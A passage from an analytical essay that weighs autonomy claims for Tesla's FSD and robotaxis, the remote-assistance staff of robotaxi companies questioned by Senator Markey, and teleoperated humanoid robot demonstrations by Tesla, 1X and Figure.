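The crash figures are still small. In *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, a newsletter highly critical of Tesla, Motorhead (2026) counts 43 robotaxi crashes in NHTSA's data since July 2025. Of these, 19 happened with a safety monitor in the front seat and 24 without one. A remote operator was driving in five of the 43. There were three driverless crashes a month from May to July, nine in August and six in September. The driverless cars had covered nearly 2 million miles by the end of September, which works out to about one reported crash for every 80,000 miles.

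That rate is less alarming than it sounds because of what counts as a crash. The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* describes an incident in Dallas in which a driverless car ran over a pothole at about 29 mph and one of its two passengers reported seeking medical care. Few human drivers would report hitting a pothole to the government, so the figure is not directly comparable with ordinary accident statistics.

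Loynds (2026), in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*, describes a similar mix for the Cybercab alone. Four of its eight crashes involved driverless cars in Austin, and four involved versions with a steering wheel, pedals and a human supervisor. In one crash the Cybercab was rear-ended in traffic, in another it collided with an SUV at 0.4 mph, and a third, in Florida, happened at 53 mph. Accounts of the injuries differ: Loynds mentions a 5 mph crash in Austin that sent someone to hospital, while Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi* reports that both injury crashes happened at higher speeds with a test driver.

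None of this shows that the robotaxis are unsafe. The fleet has driven nearly 2 million miles with nobody on board to take over, which is real evidence of autonomy and far better evidence than the film. But it doesn't make the film's caption true in 2016. "The car is driving itself" and "the person is only there for legal reasons" were statements about a particular car in a particular month, and customers spent money that month. If later success could excuse such statements, nobody could call a claim about technology false until the company gave up, and Saniger's only fault would have been running out of money.

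Tesla also said in 2016 that the cars then leaving its factory already had all the hardware they would need to drive themselves, but the robotaxis that NHTSA is reviewing are Model Ys and Cybercabs from the 2026 model year. They operate in selected cities. According to Motorhead, Tesla still cannot offer paid driverless rides in California, where it shot the film.

### Tesla's safety figures and their critics

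Most Teslas that steer themselves are privately owned cars rather than robotaxis, and their owners are supposed to be watching. Tesla advertises these cars' safety record instead of autonomy. According to Motorhead, Tesla currently claims that they have nine times fewer major collisions than human drivers. Critics object to this comparison on several grounds, some much stronger than others.

One objection is that drivers use these systems heavily on highways, which have fewer crashes per mile than city streets. By Motorhead's reading of Tesla's reports, 58% of the miles driven with Full Self-Driving are on highways, down from 64% a year earlier. If major crashes happened twice per 10 million miles on highways and six times on other roads, whether a person or the system was driving, a system with 58% of its miles on highways would have 3.7 crashes per 10 million miles. People who do 30% of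 their driving on highways would have 4.8. The system would look almost a quarter safer without being any better on either kind of road. The objection is sound, but a difference of that size is far too small to explain a ninefold advantage.

The definition of a crash could matter more. Under the federal rule for Level 2 systems, described in *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* (Lambert, 2026), a manufacturer must report a crash if the system was on within 30 seconds of the impact and either someone was hurt or killed or a vehicle needed towing. The rule includes those 30 seconds because a driver who sees trouble coming will often grab the wheel, which switches the system off, so a count limited to crashes with the system still on would miss some of its worst failures. A company could also improve the ratio by counting only severe crashes for its own cars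 but including milder ones for everyone else. Motorhead says Tesla's reports use lax methods that understate crashes, and that even these reports now show fewer miles per collision than before.

Lambert finds nearly 4,000 Tesla crashes in the federal count, about 85% of the industry's reports, but concedes that Tesla's customers probably drive more miles with such systems than other companies' customers do. Tesla also redacts the narratives in its reports, so the public usually cannot tell what happened. In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported more deaths in crashes where the filings list Autopilot or FSD as engaged, though this does not establish that the system caused the crash.

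The growth in the total is more telling than the total itself. Motorhead counts 950 Tesla crashes with airbags deployed between January and September 2026, 536 on highways and 414 elsewhere. Highway crashes rose 160% in a year and the others rose 186%. Because highway crashes rose almost as fast, the shift towards city streets can explain only a little of the increase. More driving must explain some of it, but according to Motorhead, crashes grew faster than miles driven, which would mean that the safety record is getting worse.

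The last objection, which is decisive for an autonomy claim, is that a crash rate for supervised driving measures the car and its owner together. If Tesla's test drivers in October 2016 had prevented every collision on the public road, their crash rate there would have been zero, even though the car could not go four miles without help. Tesla's figure, however good, cannot show what the car would do with nobody watching, even if every critic is wrong about road types and definitions. Only the driverless fleet's record can show that, and that fleet is new and has had more crashes since the summer.

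### What buyers waited for

In October 2016, Tesla's customers had a fairly definite idea of when their cars would drive themselves. Burgess (2016), in *All Tesla cars in production to now have full self-driving hardware*, reported that the necessary software would not arrive until 2017. The Drive reported that Musk said the hardware could support "Level 5 autonomy", the top of the SAE scale. Ferris (2016), in *All Tesla vehicles being produced now have full self-driving hardware*, quotes Musk's warning on a call that it would take "some time" to validate the software and get regulators' approval. In the same call, Musk set a goal of a fully autonomous drive from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, which Tesla did not meet.

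At first, buyers got less than Tesla's existing Autopilot offered. The Drive noted that Tesla would limit several features in the new cars, including automatic emergency braking and lane holding, until it had calibrated the new sensors. Software updates added a great deal over the following years, but the system still required a driver's attention.

Tesla's first robotaxis without safety monitors came nine years and three months after the announcement, and the Cybercab service came nearly ten years after it. Both services use newer vehicles in Tesla's fleet, so people who bought cars in 2016 are still waiting. When the DMV closed its case in February 2026, it repeated that cars sold with "Full Self-Driving Capability" could not operate as autonomous vehicles. By then, the oldest cars that Tesla had said were ready for full self-driving were more than nine years old, and their drivers still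 had to watch the road.

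## Robotaxis and the remote staff behind them

Several American companies, including Tesla, run vehicles on public roads with nobody at the wheel, and all of them employ remote staff who help when a vehicle gets stuck. The companies admit this, and Waymo, the largest robotaxi company, has described its remote staff publicly since 2024. But none of them will say how often the staff help, which an outsider would need to know to calculate an automation rate.

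Most of these companies are not start-ups in the usual sense. Waymo belongs to Alphabet, Google's parent company, and Zoox belongs to Amazon. Nuro and May Mobility are the closest to being start-ups.

### What happens when a car asks for help

Seven companies described how remote staff help their cars in early 2026 letters to Edward Markey, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts. A car requests help when its software cannot identify what its sensors detect or cannot find a way forward. Motional's letter gives the example of a car that encounters unusual traffic controls at a pick-up area. The car stops and sends the remote centre a description of the situation and a plan for getting through. A worker, who can see through the car's outside cameras, approves the plan or suggests another, such as two lane changes in a row to get around a blockage. Zoox's staff can also see the car's planned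 actions and hear the sound it picks up.

Waymo's staff also handle simpler requests, such as checking whether a car is empty or clean, or answering a yes-or-no question about something in the road. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) compares the remote staff for Aurora's driverless trucks to the dispatchers who advise human truck drivers.

The car doesn't have to follow the remote staff's advice. Waymo gives the example of a car that waited to take a suggested route because a cyclist was about to cross it. May Mobility says its software can reject, adjust or delay any suggestion if conditions on the road have changed.

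Waymo says workers answer within seconds on average, then return to a pool to wait for a request from any car in the fleet. The cars send requests even when they could confidently proceed, and in the "vast majority" of cases the car resolves the question before the worker replies. A request therefore counts as an intervention only if a person changed what the car did.

### Advice, remote driving and delay

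If a worker steered and braked the car remotely, a short connection delay could cause a crash. At 30 mph, a car travels about four metres in 300 milliseconds, so with that much delay a pedestrian ahead would be about four metres closer than they appeared on the remote driver's screen. Research that Markey cites found that a delay of this size can make remote driving dangerous.

Delay matters much less for remote advice than for remote driving, as long as the car can keep itself safe while it waits. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives a median one-way delay of 150 milliseconds to the company's American centres and 250 to those abroad. The extra tenth of a second matters little when a person spends several seconds looking at the scene and choosing an answer. The scene can change during those seconds, so the car has to check the advice against what its sensors show when the answer arrives.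 The companies say their vehicles will pull over or come to a safe stop if the connection fails.

Tesla is the only one of the seven that lets staff drive its cars directly. Tesla's letter calls this a last resort for moving a car out of an awkward position without waiting for someone to reach it. An operator can take control only when the car is stopped or moving at no more than 2 mph, and can then drive it at up to 10 mph. At 10 mph, the car travels a little over a metre during a 300-millisecond delay. The low limit makes a serious crash unlikely but does not prevent mistakes. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, describes a remote operator in Houston who drove a Model Y up a grassy slope and into a tree stump at 2 mph.

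Waymo says it has never used remote driving, but it has built a tool that lets a specially trained worker move a stopped car forward at 2 mph, at a fixed steering angle, to get it out of a lane on a fast road. This is fairly close to remote driving, though Waymo says it has used the tool only in training.

A robotaxi can be genuine even if people sometimes drive it remotely as a last resort. If a car drives itself for five miles and then needs a remote driver to back it out of a dead end, it has still done nearly all of the driving. But that trip was not fully automated, and the public cannot tell whether such trips are one in ten or one in ten thousand.

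### Senator Markey's inquiry

On 3 February, Markey (2026) sent 14 questions each to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. Eleven were about the remote operation, including where the staff work, whether they hold driving licences, whether they can drive the vehicle remotely and how long the connection takes. In the other three, he asked about training and about crashes in which remote help played a part, and requested copies of internal policies.

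Markey's most important question about autonomy was how often remote sessions occur, for example per mile or per trip, and what proportion of them lead a person to change the vehicle's driving plan. The answers would have given the number of requests and something close to the number of interventions.

The next day, at a Senate hearing, Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, revealed that some of its remote staff work in the Philippines. According to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026), the replies showed that no other company in the group uses overseas staff. Waymo has about 70 remote workers on duty at any time for some 3,000 cars, and about half of its remote staff are in two Philippine cities. The staff who handle collisions and deal with the police are all in the United States.

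Markey's office published its findings in *Remote Back Seat Operators* on 31 March 2026. The delays below come from that report, and the locations come from the companies' letters.

| Company | Can staff drive the vehicle? | One-way delay, in milliseconds | Where the staff work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | No | Not given | Texas, Pennsylvania |
| May Mobility | No | 100–140; worst case 500 | Michigan |
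| Motional | No | 300 from car to worker, 80 back | Nevada |
| Nuro | No | 200 | United States |
| Tesla | Yes, up to 10 mph | Not given | Texas, California |
| Waymo | No, apart from the unused 2 mph tool | 150 (US), 250 (Philippines) | Arizona, Michigan, Philippines |
| Zoox | No | Worst case 333 | United States |

The report treats the range of delays as a sign that each company sets its own safety threshold, which is fair because no federal standard exists. Its warning that the slowest connections could make advice useless in an emergency is weaker. The 300-millisecond finding is about remote driving, and the report itself says that nobody has established what delay would make remote advice dangerous. A car that needed a person's answer within half a second to avoid a crash would be unsafe even with a perfect connection, because people cannot assess an unfamiliar scene that fast.

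Markey's office also objects that Waymo's overseas workers need only a Philippine driving licence. Waymo says it trains them in local American road rules, tests them on each type of request and retrains them every six months. A worker who only checks whether a passenger has left a bag behind hardly needs an American licence, but one who interprets road signs and signals for a car needs to know American traffic law. An American licence is one way to show that knowledge, though Waymo's own tests could be a better way if outsiders could see the results.

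All seven companies withheld how often remote staff help their vehicles. Tesla's letter skips question 1(c), which asked about this, and Aurora answered only that the frequency "varies". Motional instead reported that help with unusual stationary obstacles fell from about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 to about 6%. That suggests its cars became much better at getting around obstacles, but it doesn't show whether the total number of remote interactions rose or fell.

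Markey asked NHTSA to investigate the industry. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) announced that he would also introduce a bill with "robust reporting requirements" and standards for delay and for the location and qualifications of remote staff. The reporting would be far more useful than the rest for judging autonomy claims. Requiring remote staff to live in the United States, for example, would not reveal how much they help.

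### The school bus in Austin

The companies all assured Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, but an incident in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026 casts doubt on this. An empty Waymo car approached a school bus that was picking up children, according to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the NTSB, the federal body that investigates transport accidents. The bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out, so traffic in both directions had to stop.

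A Waymo robotaxi stopped at a school bus before any other vehicle did. It then sent the remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?", and a worker answered "No". The car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt. Five human drivers also passed the bus illegally, one of them directly behind the Waymo.

Markey's office asked whether the worker held an American licence and whether a slow connection caused the incident. The worker was in Novi, Michigan, so the incident is poor evidence against using staff in the Philippines. The NTSB has not yet determined the cause.

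I think the incident shows a limit to a car's ability to reject mistaken answers from remote staff. If a worker suggests a path that a cyclist is in, the car can detect the cyclist and wait. But when the car sends a question because its software can't settle the answer, it has much less basis for rejecting the reply. The software could be designed not to accept a single "No" when the sensors suggest a school bus, or to send the question to a second worker, but either safeguard would mean waiting longer in traffic.

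Markey had written in February that the difference between operating a car and giving it specific directions "can be difficult to discern" in practice. Under the SAE definitions the difference is clear enough here, because the worker in Michigan did not touch the brake or the steering. But the worker's one-word answer apparently decided whether the car stayed or went, so the remote assistance was also an intervention. When a company says its staff "only give advice", it rules out remote driving, but the staff may still make decisions for the car.

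### Why the companies keep the figure secret

Waymo told Markey that the frequency of requests for help is a trade secret, because disclosing it would give competitors "deep insights" into its engineering progress and growth plans. Nuro cited security and privacy as well as confidentiality. May Mobility added that companies do not measure help in a standard way, so their numbers "aren't comparable and could be misleading".

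May Mobility's objection is the most persuasive, but a common definition would solve it. Waymo makes a related argument that the raw number of requests is "not material" because its cars resolve most of them alone. That is a good reason not to publish the number by itself, but it doesn't justify withholding the other figure Markey asked for, the proportion of requests in which a person changed the driving plan.

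Saniger allegedly also cited trade secrets as his reason for hiding Nate's dashboard. The comparison is partly unfair to Waymo, which objected to putting the figure in a letter that might become public and offered to keep talking to Markey's office. A regulator could collect the figures in confidence and publish totals. Pixel Envy's *Autonomous Car Companies Will Not Tell U.S. Senator* suggests a simpler motive, that no company wants to be the first to disclose.

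The companies also argue that asking for help makes their cars safer. A car that checks with a person before crossing an unusual junction may be better designed than one that guesses, even though its automation rate is lower. In his letter to NHTSA, Markey (2026) accepted part of this argument, saying that remote helpers are "not inherently unsafe" and may be an important backup. Publishing the rate could do harm if companies responded by making their cars ask less often than they should. I would therefore want the rate reported alongside crashes, traffic violations and stranded cars, so that people would notice if a company improved one number at the expense of the others.

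Waymo's published figures imply an upper limit on how much its remote staff can help the cars. With 70 people on duty around the clock, the staff work 11,760 hours a week, while the fleet drives about four million miles. If every worker were busy every second, each mile would receive about 11 seconds of human attention. At an average of 20 mph, a mile takes three minutes, so people could be attending to the cars for at most 6% of the driving. A staff of this size therefore could not be secretly steering the cars, but it could still help them often, because at ten seconds per answer it could handle about one request per mile.

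### Cruise's two figures

Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, disclosed how often its cars requested help only when it was already in trouble. One of its cars had injured a pedestrian in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. California withdrew Cruise's driverless permits over the collision and what the company had disclosed about it, and Cruise stopped operating its driverless fleet nationwide. In November the New York Times reported that Cruise's workers intervened every 2.5 to five miles.

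Kyle Vogt, Cruise's chief executive, replied on the discussion site Hacker News that the cars received remote assistance "2-4% of the time on average". Gizmodo's *Cruise Robotaxis Require Remote Human Assistance Every 4 to 5 Miles* reports that a spokesperson then said the cars had a session every four to five miles. Many readers took the mileage figure to mean that the cars could barely drive, though the percentage had made them seem to need hardly any help.

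Both figures can be true because one counts sessions and the other counts time. At an average speed of 12 mph, a car takes 22 and a half minutes to cover 4.5 miles. If it has one 40-second session in that time, it receives assistance for about 3% of the drive. A typical city trip of four or five miles would then include about one session. The imaginary delivery robot had the same gap between the share of time it received help and the share of trips on which it did.

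The Times's word "intervened" was probably too strong, however. Vogt explained in a comment, reproduced in Slashdot's *Cruise Confirms Robotaxis Rely On Human Assistance Every Four To Five Miles*, that the reported interval counted sessions the cars had started. In many, the car solved the problem before a person looked, and many others were quick confirmations that it could proceed. The number of times a person changed what the car did must have been lower, but Cruise never said by how much.

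Vogt also said the rate was already low enough that reducing it further would save little money. Cruise had roughly one remote worker for every 15 to 20 driverless cars, a level he described as intentionally overstaffed for a small fleet. A robotaxi company can therefore have a sound business without ever eliminating remote help. Saniger's investors, by contrast, had allegedly paid for a product that needed almost no human work.

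Markey's letter cites a former Waymo remote operator who told Reuters in 2021 of having to "disengage" the system about 30 times a day. Waymo had reported only 21 disengagements in more than 600,000 miles of driving in 2020. Markey calls the reason for the gap unclear. The operator may have been counting every request for help, whereas California's disengagement reports do not include them all.

### Less help per mile, more help in total

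Waymo says that its rate of requests per mile has fallen materially over time. The total number of requests could still have grown if its cars drove enough additional miles. Suppose, for example, that each car in a fleet drives 1,000 miles a week and each request takes 30 seconds of a worker's time.

| | Early fleet | Later fleet | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 500 | 3,000 | six times as many |
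| Miles per week | 500,000 | 3,000,000 | six times as many |
| Requests per 100 miles | 10 | 2.5 | down 75% |
| Requests per week | 50,000 | 75,000 | up 50% |
| Hours of remote work per week | 417 | 625 | up 50% |

The software has improved a great deal, since a car now goes 40 miles between requests for help instead of ten. But the fleet has grown faster than the request rate has fallen, so the company has to hire more remote staff. A critic could cite the hiring as proof that the cars still depend on people, while the company could answer that a 75% fall in requests per mile shows they depend on people less. Only the rate measures how autonomous each car is. The total number of requests matters for the wage bill and for coping when many cars need help at once.

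Walford reports that a power cut in December 2025 stalled nearly 1,600 Waymo cars. If that many cars requested help at once and 70 workers spent 30 seconds on each, the last car would wait more than 11 minutes. A low average rate of requests would not rule out such delays.

### Safety is a separate question

Waymo's crash record is strong evidence, but mainly about its cars' safety rather than their autonomy. A car that stopped and asked a person for help at every junction might never hit anything, and a car that never asked for help could drive badly.

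Waymo reports that its cars drove 271 million miles with nobody at the wheel through June 2026, in five metropolitan areas. It estimates that they had 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag deployed, 82% fewer with any injury and 95% fewer that caused serious injury or death than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places, regardless of fault. The any-injury figure is the same as in Waymo (2026), an analysis published in June that covered driving through the end of March.

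The 95% figure is based on few crashes. Waymo reports 55 fewer than expected, which implies that its cars had about three and human drivers would have had about 58. The airbag figure is more reliable because it is based on more crashes, roughly 78 against an expected 435. Waymo chose the comparison method, but outside researchers have reached a similar conclusion from earlier data. In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, the insurer-funded research institute IIHS examined about 50 million driverless miles and found 64 crashes serious enough that a driver would probably have had to report them to the police.

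A Hunter College analysis contradicts this sharply. According to Walford, it found that Waymo's rate of crashes with serious injury or death was 1.5 times that of New York City's for-hire drivers. It compared Waymo with professional drivers in another city rather than average drivers in the same one, but that alone can hardly explain the gap. If both analyses counted serious crashes in the same way, average drivers in Waymo's cities would have them at 30 times the rate of New York's for-hire drivers, which is hard to believe. The two analyses must be counting different things, and the Hunter figure does not overturn the much larger body of evidence on less severe crashes.

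Waymo's record is also some evidence of autonomy, unlike Tesla's figures for supervised driving. Remote staff take seconds to answer, so they cannot brake for a child who runs into the road, and the software must be avoiding those collisions by itself. But the record doesn't show how many trips would have ended at the roadside without a remote worker.

Crash counts also leave out cars that block others without crashing. In July NHTSA's administrator gave the industry until the end of the month to stop its vehicles from obstructing emergency crews. After a shooting in Austin, Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) argued that remote supervision has limits when a car or the public needs urgent help.

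California acted on a danger of this kind in November 2026. ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026) reports that three driverless Waymos drove into a freeway construction zone on 5 November, and that another tried to get past highway patrol cars holding back traffic in San Francisco the next day. Waymo said the construction-zone incidents involved no injuries or collisions, so they would not have worsened its crash figures. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles still called Waymo's freeway driving "an imminent hazard to public safety", because similar incidents had happened in May and people work in those zones. On 11 November, the department barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways until the company shows that it has fixed the problem.

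Waymo stopped offering freeway rides in every market that had them, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin, but its cars continued to carry passengers on city streets. It is still testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel.

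## Humanoid robot videos and remote control

People in Austin can see robotaxis get stuck on public streets, but most people have seen humanoid robots only in videos that the makers filmed and chose to publish. The footage is usually real, but it can mislead viewers into believing that a robot does a chore by itself, reliably and at a useful speed.

The human shape makes this worse. Jonathan Hurst, a co-founder of the humanoid maker Agility Robotics, said in Ars Technica's *The skeptic's guide to humanoid robots going viral on the Internet* (June 2026) that people assume a robot that dances like a person can do everything else a dancing person can. He said many start-ups "prey on that" to raise money.

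### How real footage can mislead

In the usual form of teleoperation, an operator wears a virtual-reality headset that shows the view from the robot's cameras, and the robot copies the operator's arm and hand movements. A video made this way is good evidence of what the robot's body can do, but the operator interprets what the cameras show and makes all the decisions. Teleoperation can look the same on screen as scripted motion or autonomy. Dipam Patel, a doctoral student in computer science at Purdue University, told Ars Technica to take any demonstration with "a very big pinch of salt" unless the company or research paper explicitly says the robot is completely autonomous.

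A video of a robot working on its own can also mislead, because the company chooses which take to publish. If a robot succeeds in 20% of its attempts, and one attempt does not affect the next, a team that films 20 attempts has about a 99% chance of recording at least one success (1 − 0.8²⁰).

| Success rate per attempt | Chance of at least one success in 5 takes | In 20 takes |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 23% | 64% |
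| 20% | 67% | 99% |
| 50% | 97% | over 99.9% |
| 90% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

If a company films 20 takes, a robot that succeeds one time in five is almost as likely to produce a good video as one that succeeds nine times in ten, so a viewer who sees only that video can hardly tell which robot it shows.

Cuts make a weak robot look even better. If a chore has five steps and the robot manages each one 20% of the time, it completes all five in a single shot about once in 3,125 attempts. If the editor can cut between steps, the team needs only five takes of each step on average, or 25 in all. Ludovic Righetti, a roboticist quoted in NYU's *Elon Musk's humanoid robot*, noticed that in one film of Tesla's Optimus, only a slow walk on flat ground lasted more than a few seconds without a cut. When a film never shows a whole task in a single shot, Righetti takes it as a sign that the robot does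 the task badly. He says that scientific papers in the field require uncut footage.

Speeding up a video hides how slow a robot is. In early tests of NEO, a home robot from the start-up 1X, loading three items into a dishwasher took five minutes and folding one sweater took two, according to DroneXL (2025). At four times normal speed, loading the dishwasher would take 75 seconds, and the robot would look careful rather than slow. Patel says that companies sometimes disclose a playback speed of two or four times normal, so it is worth looking for a caption.

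The robot may also have practised with the objects in the film. Sergey Levine, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-founder of the robotics company Physical Intelligence, told Ars Technica that pouring wine from any bottle into any glass in any environment is "a lot harder" than one backflip on a stage.

An experiment by 1X (2026) supports Levine's point. The company compared three versions of the software that controls NEO, two of which had missed part of the training. All three did about equally well at grabbing chips, the only task in the comparison that resembled the robot's own training data, so a video of that task would have looked much the same with any of them. Only the fully trained version ever succeeded at scrubbing a dish, which was an unfamiliar task.

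### What one laboratory kept out of frame

In Just Tech's *Behind the Curtain*, an ethnographer who spent a year inside a robotics laboratory describes how such videos are made. After months of failed attempts, the team's humanoid took the cap off a bottle in a jittery, hesitant motion. That success became one second of the demonstration video, which left out the failures, the engineers who had guided the robot's movements by hand, and the arrangement of the room to suit the robot's limits.

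The ethnographer also saw people hide human help at live events. At a conference, a speaker asked a humanoid for a hug and it embraced him, while an operator with a VR headset controlled its every movement out of the audience's sight. In a robot race, four engineers accompanied one team's humanoid around an obstacle course. Two held a frame that would catch it if it fell, and two steered it by keyboard and remote control. The camera operator stood close to them but filmed only the robot.

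Repairs took up much of the laboratory's time. A senior roboticist estimated one repair at ten hours of continuous work, and repairs often lasted between several days and two weeks. When a four-legged robot lost its connection and the ethnographer asked why, two engineers laughed and said there were "thirty possibilities". One called the work "tinkering" and "not that impressive at all", so the engineers saw little reason to mention it to outsiders, though they did not think of it as something to conceal.

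The essay's conclusion that machine autonomy "is not a real feature" but a performance sustained by hidden workers goes too far, because it treats all of this labour alike. The operator behind the hug and the engineers with the keyboard were controlling the robot during the task, so any claim that it acted alone would be false. A mechanic who spends two weeks repairing a robot does not make its next unaided action any less autonomous. Repairs still matter to a buyer, because a robot that works alone for an hour and then needs two engineers for a week would be useless in a home.

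The essay describes a single laboratory, so it doesn't show how common hidden operators are. Humanoid Guide's *Robotics Summit Report Flags Humanoid Teleoperation Limits* gives a broader estimate, though not a count, from Chris Matthieu of RealSense, which makes cameras for robots. At the Robotics Summit in Boston in May 2026, he said that most of the humanoids people see "are being teleoperated" or have very specific paths and chores.

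### Tesla's Optimus events

Tesla's Optimus humanoid robots served drinks to guests and played rock, paper, scissors with them at the company's robotaxi event in October 2024. *Tesla promotes Optimus as its next big breakthrough* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports that people were apparently controlling some of the robots remotely, which Tesla had not advertised. The Los Angeles Times reported that Tesla may have used operators because Musk asked late in the preparations to include the robots.

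Tesla did not completely hide the human assistance. A voice from at least one robot told a guest, "Today, I'm assisted by a human; I'm not yet fully autonomous." That answer was honest, but only people nearby heard it, and far more people saw the clips that spread online. Some of those viewers were probably investors, and Musk has said that Optimus could account for up to 80% of Tesla's value.

A year later Musk explicitly claimed autonomy. In October 2025 he said that the movements in a video of Optimus practising martial arts were "AI, not tele-operated". He told investors that "nobody was controlling it" when an Optimus did kung fu with the actor Jared Leto at a film premiere. These statements rule out a remote operator, but the movements could still have been scripted, with AI keeping the robot balanced. A kung fu display is also an easier test than a dishwasher task because the robot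 doesn't have to pick anything up.

Tesla held an event at its Miami showroom on 6 and 7 December 2025, where an Optimus robot handed out bottles of water. Tesla's invitation, *The Future of Autonomy Visualized*, advertised an exhibit with a simulation of what the company's cars and robots see. It did not say that the robot would be working by itself, though a visitor could easily have assumed so from the title.

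In a video posted to Reddit, the robot then knocked some bottles off the table, raised both hands towards its head and fell over backwards. Many viewers thought the gesture looked like a person taking off a VR headset, and inferred that an operator had done so while the robot was still copying the operator's arms. Electrek (2025) concluded that Tesla still appeared to rely on teleoperation for its demonstrations. Newsio's *Tesla Optimus robot takes a suspicious tumble in new demo* (2025) carries the same report and adds that nothing at the event was "autonomous".

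The inference is good, but nobody has confirmed it. Tesla had used operators at an earlier event, and it is hard to see why a robot losing its balance would reach for its face. Quiroz-Gutierrez treats the cause as unknown and notes that Tesla has trained its robots with workers in motion-capture suits and VR headsets. Software trained that way might conceivably repeat a gesture from its training data, but that seems less likely than an operator forgetting to disconnect. Tesla did not immediately respond to questions. Even if an operator was controlling the robot in Miami, that would not make Musk's statements about the kung fu false, because they concerned other performances.

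### NEO, a robot that comes with its operators

1X, founded in Norway and now based in California, tells customers that people will sometimes control its robot, NEO. It opened orders in October 2025 at $20,000, or $499 a month. *NEO Home Robot* (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025), the launch announcement, promised that from the first day NEO would open doors for guests, fetch things and turn off the lights at night. If NEO doesn't know how to do a chore, the owner can schedule a "1X Expert" to guide it.

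The expert is a worker who uses a VR headset to control the robot remotely during hours the owner has chosen, according to Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot 'NEO' Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores*. The owner can put rooms off limits and have the software blur people's faces. BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* reports that operators take over only on request, that the owner can end a session at any time, and that NEO's ears light up blue while an operator is in control.

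1X's wording still makes its robot sound more autonomous than it is. Its order page, *NEO*, gives "Get the door" as the example of autonomy but lists "Laundry" under Scheduled Expert Mode, in which an expert can "remotely supervise" NEO's actions. "Supervise" suggests that the expert mostly watches and occasionally steps in. Bernt Børnich, the chief executive, was more direct when he said that "much of the work will be done by teleoperators in the beginning". The NESS (2025) quotes the website's claim that "NEO works autonomously by default" and observes that, according to early reports, the exceptions covered almost any domestic chore. Saniger allegedly described Nate's human workers in a similar way, as help with "edge cases", but 1X's customers know about the operators and can ask which chores need one.

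Journalists and 1X have supplied most of the evidence on what NEO can do unaided. Merritt (2026) reports in *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you* that NEO performed no tasks autonomously when the Wall Street Journal tried it before its launch. So when NEO took minutes over a few dishes in early tests, better decision-making software would not necessarily have made it faster, because a person was already making the decisions.

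In January 2026, 1X published results for NEO acting without an operator. The software takes a written instruction and an image of the scene and generates a short video of the robot carrying out the instruction. It then works out which movements would produce that video, and NEO performs those movements. 1X ran its main test tasks, such as ironing a shirt and opening a sliding door, 30 times each, and said that pouring and drawing were still difficult. NEO succeeded in 30% of its attempts to pull a tissue from a box. At that rate, a team that films ten attempts has a 97% chance of recording at least one success.

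Generating eight videos and using the best one raised the success rate on the tissue task to 45%. 1X says a person can choose the best video, or software could do it. If a person chooses, that is an intervention, so the attempt should not count towards an automation rate.

The January system was also far from doing a whole chore. It needed 11 seconds of computing to plan five seconds of movement, plus one second to extract the actions, so on longer tasks the robot would stand still for more than two thirds of the time. Børnich nevertheless said that NEO could turn "any prompt into new actions", a claim that *Neo humanoid maker 1X releases world model* called lofty and not entirely accurate. To its credit, 1X published the robot's failures alongside its successes in a technical post, so readers could see how limited it was.

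The company was less forthcoming in July, when it announced new hands with touch-sensitive skin. 1X's *NEO's Hands* (2026) shows the robot sorting fruit, lists tasks such as fitting light bulbs and zipping up a jacket, and states that NEO can now perform "virtually any task" a person can do with their hands. That may be nearly right as a claim about the hardware, but the announcement does not say which clips were autonomous. According to 钟 (2026), in *1X NEO机器人手部大升级*, Wired learned that engineers had pre-programmed or remotely controlled some of the movements. The Next Web's *Home robots already walk* (2026) called NEO's autonomy "still a work in progress" and asked for a film of one ordinary chore from start to finish.

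heise's *1X to deliver humanoid household robot Neo to US customers in 2026* reported in May 2026 that 1X had begun full production in Hayward, California, and planned to deliver the first robots to private customers by the end of the year. That October, Компьютерра's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026) still described NEO as a robot controlled by an operator in a VR headset. The evidence suggests that NEO can manage simple errands and some short movements by itself, with mixed success, but needs a person for most housework. 1X could make this clearer by publishing the share of chores that NEO completes without an operator.

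### Figure's robots at BMW

The dispute over Figure AI, a Californian start-up founded in 2022, was about how much work its robots were doing rather than who was controlling them. Its chief executive, Brett Adcock, said in an August 2024 BMW Group press release that its second humanoid, Figure 02, could perform a wide range of complex tasks "fully autonomously". BMW was testing the robot at its factory in Spartanburg, South Carolina. In a Fortune investigation, *Is the CEO of the heavily funded humanoid robot startup Figure AI*, Del Rey (2025) compared Adcock's later statements with those of a BMW spokesperson.

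| Date in 2025 | What Adcock said | What BMW said |
|---|---|---|
| February | Figure has "a fleet of robots performing end-to-end operations" | One robot at a time practises picking up and placing parts outside production hours |
| Early March | The robots are "running everyday" at the plant | The robot moved into production hours at some point in March |
| 31 March | "This isn't a test" | One robot is doing the same limited chore during production |

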